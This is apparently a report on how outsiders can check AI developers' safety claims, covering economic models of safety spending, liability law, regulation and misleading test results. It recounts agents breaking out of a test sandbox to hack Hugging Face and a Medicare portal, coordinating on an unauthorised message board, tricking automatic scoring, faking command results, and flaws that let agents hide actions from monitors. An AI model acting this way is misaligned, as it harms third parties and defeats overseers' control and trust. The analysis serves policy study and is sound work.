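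Developers also have entire models that they have not released. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the July break-in as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so no customer could have tested it. Unreleased models also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's recent study of AI research at Anthropic, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had kept to its earlier pace. That argument is hard to sustain once internal models are included.

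Developers also know about incidents. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

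Outsiders also know little about how many people and how much computing power a developer devotes to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. The following year, people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received that share. Nobody outside the company could have checked the pledge while the team existed, although doing so would have required only figures on computing use and no judgement about what a model might do.

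### Good reasons for secrecy and convenient ones

Some secrecy protects the public, as with the records of Anthropic's biological tests. A description of an unrepaired security flaw would also help an attacker. Records of conversations may contain customers' private information. Companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry commercial secrets to a competitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

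One way to test a developer's reason for withholding information is to ask whether it would still apply to a regulator or auditor with a duty of confidentiality. The risk of helping an attacker is a strong reason not to publish a document, but a much weaker reason to stop a vetted inspector from reading it in a secure room. Every extra reader does add some risk of a leak.

Security concerns justify keeping only certain information secret, and only for as long as necessary. An unrepaired flaw justifies withholding the method of a break-in until somebody fixes the flaw, but not hiding the break-in from the victim. Knowing how many people work on safety gives an attacker almost no help, so a company that withholds the number on security grounds is probably using security as an excuse.

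Outsiders can't easily judge whether a redaction is justified. METR acknowledged that the public version of its Anthropic study omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic may well have been protecting research methods that its rivals would want, but the missing passages could also be embarrassing. Readers have to take METR's word for what the omitted findings support.

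The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and the list of companies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release.

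The scores measure how much a company discloses, not how safe its products are, so a company could score high by candidly describing a dangerous model. But the range from 14 to 95 is hard to reconcile with complete unravelling. If customers assumed the worst about whatever a company left out, few companies would disclose so little that they scored 14.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, and nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed the break-in.

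Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public learned later that month.

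The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, the evidence was in records that OpenAI held but had not examined. For at least the remaining 29, OpenAI knew about the break-in but Australia did not. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that during that time the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met.

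ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". This reason is partly legitimate, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time and OpenAI had a very large number of records to work through. But during the delay, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, though it had OpenAI's description to guide it. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later.

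According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that its model had seen patients' records. Services Australia could check this against its own records from the server, which it searched for any activity that OpenAI had not mentioned. This was verification in the strict sense, and it was possible because the victim held evidence that the developer did not control. A person defamed by a chatbot, or a voter who has received a cloned voice call, usually has no such evidence.

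Australian officials then kept the information to themselves for a while. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Officials had reasonable grounds for this while staff were still checking the portal, but staff emails also show concern about whether OpenAI would go public first, an example of how outsiders who learn a secret can acquire their own reasons for keeping it.

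### The Hugging Face break-in

In the Hugging Face case, the victim learned of the attack before the developer did. OpenAI believed it had sealed off its test environment from the internet, but the agents got out. Dubach, working from Hugging Face's timeline, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into the company's main systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

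Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. As with Medicare, though, the company already had evidence of a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

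OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the unedited reasoning the models wrote along the way, and arranged conversations with its staff.

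With this material, the investigators could count the agents and study their motives. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The transcripts suggested that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing the test answers, the motive given in early accounts, was a secondary aim. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a command appear to produce a false result, although they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Hugging Face could have found little of this in its own records, which covered what the agents did on its systems but not why.

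The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's inquiry and repairs. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards since May and that the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. To help read the transcripts, they relied on OpenAI's models, including one that had taken part in the incident. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that this automated analysis was often swayed by the agents' justifications.

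LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* disagreed about whether the work was independent. One objected that OpenAI could redact the report and could refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for two days of access and twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and METR and Redwood took no payment. The restrictions are a good reason not to treat the report as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards now work, though they give little reason to doubt what the investigators found in the transcripts.

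### What each depth of access allows

METR and Redwood had more access in a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to try out an arrangement that gave them access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. Outsiders probably could not have found these flaws from transcripts of the Hugging Face attack or from any amount of conversation with a released model.

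| What the outsider can examine | What it can conclude | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer's argument is sound if the evidence is as described | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| A released model | That a fault exists, if testing finds one | What unreleased models can do, or how the model behaves without its safeguards |
| Unreleased models and records of their reasoning | What a model can do, and often why it acted as it did | Whether the developer handed over a fair selection, and how well its safeguards work |
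| Internal code, records and staff | Whether the developer's safeguards and practices match its claims | What lies outside the agreed scope, and faults that nobody has looked for |

An investigator can get more access without the public learning more. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system, while the public received a broad summary, with redactions of material that METR and Redwood were not free to disclose. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The exercise produced perhaps the most useful findings of the summer for OpenAI's engineers, but it gave outsiders much less information than the Hugging Face report did.

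METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent. If they are not, outsiders will have to rely heavily on the reputation of the evaluators who were given access, much as buyers in Akerlof's market would rely on a certificate.

### What the law can compel

OpenAI chose to admit these investigators, and it set the terms. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to the Czech Computertrends report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

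Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses a demand for information under the AI Act, or gives misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is strong when the Commission already suspects what a company is concealing, but much weaker when officials don't know what to ask for. For example, they could not have requested the file on the Medicare break-in before learning of the break-in.

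Providers must report serious incidents even without such a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company places a model on the market. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack never reached the market, so the duty may not have covered it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover models that developers use internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks from these models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full text for five years. This limits self-serving secrecy better than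 a general exemption would, because a company that redacts too much leaves a record of it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare break-in, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August in California and by 15 August in New York, instead of writing on 10 September. Neither rule would have made OpenAI examine its records sooner.

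SB 53 probably would not have applied, however. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Medicare agent read some statistics and file names. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false results in the Hugging Face transcripts might meet that description, though OpenAI could reasonably argue that they don't. These thresholds keep regulators from receiving many trivial reports, but they also exclude minor incidents that could warn of serious ones.

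Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they know what a regulator should ask about. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws. In August 2026 the EU extended its whistleblower protections to cover breaches of the AI Act. OpenAI's past agreements with departing staff show why such protections matter. In 2024 the company released former employees from terms that had barred them from criticising it, after reports that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

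Australia is planning rules that would cover incidents like the Medicare breach. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government also plans to legislate in 2027 and to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. It published the recommendations but withheld the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the findings support the recommendations.

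Head Topics reports that companies that disclose incidents promptly should receive some protection from those penalties. The Medicare break-in is a good argument for this, because OpenAI discovered it by going back through its records after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that had never looked would have had nothing to report, and would have been better off under a rule that punished every reported incident.

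## Why developers may spend too little on safety

A company that doesn't look for incidents avoids both the cost of looking and the trouble of reporting them. Developers have a similar reason to spend less on many kinds of safety work, because they pay the whole cost while other people get much of the benefit. A simple model shows how much this can reduce a developer's spending.

### A firm that bears only part of the harm

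Suppose a firm spends s on safety, and an accident that does harm L then happens with probability p(s), which falls as s rises. The firm bears a share f of the harm, through compensation, fines, lost customers or damage to itself, and other people bear the rest. A firm that cares only about money will choose s to minimise

s + f · p(s) · L

Society bears all of the harm, so it would want the firm to choose as if f were 1.

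Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, and its probability is 0.1·exp(−0.1s), where s is the firm's safety spending in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing has a 10% chance of an accident, and every extra $7 million roughly halves that chance. The first million cuts the expected harm by about $9.5 million. Later millions achieve less, and the firm stops when another million would save it only a million. It therefore spends s = 10·ln(10f), where f is the share of the harm it bears, or nothing if f is 0.1 or less.

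| Share of the harm the firm bears | Safety spending ($m) | Remaining chance of an accident | Expected harm ($m) | Spending plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | 1% | 10 | 33 |
| 20% | 7 | 5% | 50 | 57 |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

The firm that bears 20% of the harm spends $7 million on safety, and spending more would lose it money. Going to $23 million would cost it another $16 million and cut its own expected losses by only $8 million, although it would cut total expected losses by $40 million. A firm that bears 10% of the harm spends nothing, because even the first $1 million would save it slightly less than $1 million.

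A firm that bears all the harm still leaves a 1% risk, because reducing it further would cost more than the harm prevented. So some remaining risk doesn't show that a product's maker spent too little on safety. But a firm that bears all the harm can still spend too little if it underestimates the risk. If it believes the probability is half its true value, it spends $16 million and leaves a 2% risk. The curve relating spending to risk in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real one for an advanced AI model, which makes it hard for an outsider to say how much spending would be enough.

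### Firms that cannot pay

A court can order a firm to pay for all the harm it causes, but the firm cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the firm in the example has assets of $200 million, it can lose at most $200 million in a billion-dollar accident. It therefore spends $7 million on safety, as it would if it were liable for only a fifth of the harm.

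The shortfall in safety spending grows with the size of the possible disaster. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, society would want the firm to spend $46 million to cut the risk to 0.1%. But the firm has only $200 million to lose, so it still spends $7 million and leaves a 5% risk.

The largest AI developers can pay for a billion-dollar accident, so the limit on what a company can pay in damages matters little for most of the harm they are likely to do. It matters a great deal for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, which could cost trillions. It also matters for small companies that adapt other people's models, and for any company that puts its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would help by giving insurers a reason to check a company's safety work, but they would need a way to estimate the risk.

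### Racing to be first

So far the firm has had no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its progress is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. Losing to a winner that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which measures how much they mind being beaten.

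Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3. Enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either of them. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.3, so that its rival could not pull ahead even with no safety at all, and the chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity were 0.5, the rival would get something from the leader's success and be less willing to risk disaster to win, so the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

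When more teams compete, the leading team usually has a smaller lead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

More information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, the chance of disaster falls to 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team that doesn't know where it stands can only slightly improve its odds of winning by giving up some safety, whereas a team that knows its rival is just behind has to give up nearly all of it to stay ahead. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing how far ahead each developer is, but not about letting outsiders check safety work, which could reassure rivals that nobody is gaining by neglecting it.

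These results depend on strong assumptions, namely that a single winner takes the only prize and that giving up safety always makes a team faster. If teams differ greatly in skill, carelessness rarely changes who wins, and the race becomes much safer. Askell and colleagues add that AI development may have no finishing line, and companies may just keep trying to stay ahead of each other. This would still reward speed but make any one lead less valuable. Companies that arrive later can also copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets this outweighs the advantage of being first. The race model is therefore more useful for explaining why a narrow lead is dangerous than for estimating how dangerous it is.

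### Careful only if the others are

Askell and colleagues think many AI companies would like to be more careful than competition allows. They describe this as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Suppose two companies each earn 6 if both are careful and 3 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 1. A company earns more by hurrying whether the other is careful (8 instead of 6) or hurries (3 instead of 1), so both hurry and earn 3, although both would prefer 6.

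Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them change these numbers. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more when all are careful (raising the 6), lose more when all hurry (lowering the 3), lose less by being careful alone (raising the 1), or gain less by hurrying alone (lowering the 8). The fifth condition is trust, which would not help by itself in this example, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by hurrying. But if hurrying alone earned 5 instead of 8, each company would want to be careful as long as it expected the other to be. The outcome would then depend on whether each could check what the other was doing, which is about as hard for rivals as for other outsiders.

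Drug makers also have strong reasons to race, since the first effective medicine of its kind can earn billions. But they cannot win by skipping trials, because regulators in most rich countries won't let them sell a new medicine without evidence that it is safe and works. A company that hurried would earn less than a careful one. Each company also knows that its rivals have to run trials, and patents give it years to recover the cost.

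Drug makers test their products for safety largely because the law requires it. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the medicine for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. Congress changed the law the following year. A similar rule could apply to AI developers, but a regulator would first have to decide what they must show about a model before releasing it. That is harder to decide for a general-purpose model than for a medicine with a stated use.

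### Would testing and liability be enough?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that is harmed by its product as much as any other member of the public, but ignores the harm to everyone else. In a community of 999 households and one developer, the developer tolerates 1,000 times as much harm per person as would be best for the community. It also tests too rarely. When the harm is moderately uncertain, it releases the product to everyone, although a trial on a small group would be better for society.

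In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer that must pay for all the harm its product causes avoids taking too much risk before it knows how harmful the product is, and withdraws the product if it turns out to be too harmful. If the developer's payments are capped at its revenue, it still withdraws such a product but takes too much risk beforehand. Combining this cap with compulsory testing came close to the best outcome, provided that testing was cheap. Requiring a regulator's approval was not enough, because developers would still design products that were too risky.

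In their 2025 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the harm their products will do. Under that assumption, making developers pay for actual damage fails, because a developer that expects no damage doesn't expect to pay. A regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects, but to set the right amount it would need to know how optimistic each developer is, and every developer will claim to be worried if optimists are charged more.

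The revised paper instead recommends that a regulator decide whether the product needs a limited trial, set the trial's size, and then approve or forbid general release. This works in the model whatever the developer believes. The size matters because the trial exposes real users and bystanders to the product, and an optimistic developer would include too many people. The May 2026 version keeps the recommendation.

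The two conclusions about regulatory approval differ partly because the developer chooses how novel its product will be in the earlier model, while the later model starts with a finished product. Approval can stop the release of a dangerous product but is less effective at influencing what companies decide to build. In the later model, everyone also sees the same trial results. A regulator that relied on the developer's account of a trial would be in a weaker position, because the developer could distort the results.

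### Regulating the developer or its customers

When one company builds a general model and another adapts it, a rule for one of them can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe.

In one economic model, a developer and a specialist company first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer then brings the product up to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Safer products earn more, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25.

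Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then stop contributing, because the specialist will do all the work rather than lose the product. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than before. A weaker standard can reduce safety more. With an equal split, a standard of 0.38 also leads the developer to stop contributing, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

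Safety standards for both companies can help. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have gained by meeting these levels without a regulator, but neither could rely on the other to keep its promise.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a legal minimum for safety does not backfire when one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Each firm adds safety work until the total reaches a target. If the target is 10, a firm adds 6 when the provider contributes 4, and 4 when the provider contributes 6. A legal minimum of 8 leaves the total at 10, while a minimum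 of 12 raises it to 12.

The models differ mainly in how the adapting company responds when the developer does less safety work. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, each extra unit of safety earns the same revenue but costs the adapting company more than the last. Without regulation, the adapting company therefore adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has done, and any cut by the developer reduces the revenue they share. A legal minimum forces the adapting company to make up for the cut, which gives the developer a reason to do less. In Tsoy's model, each unit of work costs the same but brings a smaller benefit as the product becomes safer. The adapting companies therefore aim for a fixed total level of safety and make up for a developer that does less, even without a legal minimum.

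The two models also differ in when the companies negotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to divide the revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that then invests less keeps the same share, whereas in Tsoy's they agree fees after the provider has invested, so a provider that does less work earns less.

Real companies may behave as either paper assumes. A medical software company that must achieve a certain error rate will work harder on a poor model, as in Tsoy's account. One that runs the same checks on every model it buys is more like the specialist in the other paper. Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Both assume that the regulator can enforce its standard, so they don't show what happens when outsiders cannot tell whether a product meets it.

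### The case that ordinary incentives are enough

A developer may bear a larger share of the harm than these models suggest. Business customers don't want an AI model that deletes their files or insults their own customers, so a company that sells one will lose business and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. Its managers and staff are exposed to the same dangers as everyone else, and many of them care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues, who worry about competition, assume that companies care only about profit, but they do so to study a kind of worst case and don't believe it is true.

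Competition can increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, a firm with fewer costly accidents takes sales from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Stiffer competition can also reduce spending, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect. The technology's provider may still spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the technology but it receives only part of the gain.

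Customer demand gives developers a good reason to fix common faults, but a much weaker one to prevent rare harms or harms to strangers. Reputation can protect strangers, but only if people find out who caused the harm. Suppose people trace one accident in five to the firm responsible, and the firm pays in full for each of those. On average it pays for 20% of the harm, so in the earlier example it would spend $7 million on safety instead of $23 million. The Medicare break-in, which nobody noticed at the time, suggests that outsiders may be able to trace only a small share of AI incidents. Better detection would encourage developers to spend more on safety, even if the penalties stayed the same.

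Developers have a real incentive to make a technology safe when it could harm them too, but people can easily overestimate that incentive. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. It had strong reasons to avoid an accident, but it accepted the risk for the military advantage. In January 1968, one of the bombers crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, and the United States soon ended the patrols, so the incentive did eventually work. But people in Greenland had been living with a danger they had not chosen and could do little about.

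Nuclear weapons are unusual because they are extremely valuable to their owners and are meant to kill other people. Most AI products are more like ordinary goods, and a model that often harmed its users would not sell for long. The bomber example is most relevant to AI systems that promise a decisive commercial or military advantage, because their developers may accept a serious risk to themselves and everyone else.

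### The debate over liability

Liability law could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better when firms know more than regulators about the risks, since firms can then choose the cheapest precautions. He argued that regulation works better when a firm could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers know far more about their models than regulators do, but they could not pay for the worst disasters, and victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them or how. Shavell's argument therefore supports using liability for ordinary accidents and adding regulation for catastrophes.

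Some lawyers think liability could cover catastrophes too. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have been far worse. Suppose an accident did $10 million of harm but showed that the developer had run a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster. A court could add $1 billion to the damages, so the developer would pay for the risk while it could still afford to. But somebody would have to persuade the court that the risk was 1% and not 0.01%, and the best evidence is likely to be in the developer's files.

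The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, leaving the AI Act and a revised directive on defective products in place, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. The revised directive treats software as a product and can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet. These changes may help people who are injured or lose property, but they won't enable a developer to pay for a catastrophe.

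Which company is liable may matter less than people expect. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms that use a model to its provider leaves safety spending unchanged, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. But Tsoy assumes that every company can pay the damages it owes. If a small company adapts a large developer's model and would go bankrupt after an accident, making the developer liable as well gives a company that can pay a reason to prevent the accident.

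### What developers have done under pressure

Some conduct by AI companies fits the race model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. An outsider can infer that testers had less time to follow up surprising results, but not that the tests found less, because automation may have let testers do the same work faster. To tell, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and whether longer testing would have caught any problems that emerged after release.

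Developers have also made their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A buyer or regulator therefore cannot treat the published requirements as fixed, although the clause does not show that OpenAI has lowered its standards.

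When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, the size of a leader's lead limits how much it can do for safety without falling behind.

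Anthropic may have removed the old pledge because it wanted to protect its business, or because it sincerely believed that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Outsiders cannot tell which from the policy, since either motive would produce the same wording. They can conclude that the pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic was able to remove it around the time keeping it might have become expensive.

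Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

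The companies probably lost valuable time by pausing, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which a company with close rivals gives up nearly all of its safety. But they paused after incidents that had already attracted attention or were likely to, when carrying on does the most damage to a company's reputation. So the pauses are better evidence that companies respond to visible failures than that they prevent hidden ones. Outsiders also could not easily confirm that the training had stopped, although records of computing use would show it.

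OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is stronger evidence than a short pause, because OpenAI gave up the expected sales of a new model and acted on a test result before customers could be harmed. Outsiders could see that the model was not on sale, but not whether OpenAI still used it internally, where its agents had caused trouble before, or how much the decision was motivated by safety and how much by wanting to avoid the likely damage from another public failure.

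When a company gives something up for safety, it shows that it bears some of the harm or cares about it, but not that it is doing enough. In the first example, the firm that bears a fifth of the harm spends $7 million that it could have kept, but still leaves five times the risk that it would if it bore all the harm. To tell this firm apart from the one that spends $23 million, an outsider would need to know how much risk remained, and would have to get most of the evidence from tests that the company runs or pays for.

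## Why test results and audits can mislead

Before an outsider reads a safety result, people have decided what to test, chosen which results to publish, and checked the work. The developer often pays the people who do the checking. Each person involved may have a reason to prefer favorable results. They can usually make such results more likely without falsifying any numbers, so a result can be accurate and still mislead.

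### How Volkswagen passed

American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public, which makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals to detect when the car was being tested. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

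In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads with portable equipment. It expected cars sold in America to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory.

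The engineers published their results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and recalled the cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

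The engineers needed neither Volkswagen's code nor its permission. They needed a car, a road and an instrument, and they knew what number to look for. Outsiders can test a released AI model in ordinary use in much the same way, but few of its possible harms come out of a pipe where somebody can measure them. Even with a clear measurement, it took 16 months and a regulator's threat to get an explanation. (Language models can sometimes recognise tests too, usually without anybody having programmed them to.)

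### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also mislead readers with honest measurements by running many and publishing only the best. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions there and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

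Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance in the voting moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average. A rival that tests one version and publishes the result will get the right score on average. Every score is genuine, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 26 tests cannot correct for them.

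Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. In one of their experiments, training on such data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a similar test.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the analysis, arguing that votes collected after a model's release soon correct a lucky score. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't address a company learning what the voters like. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result.

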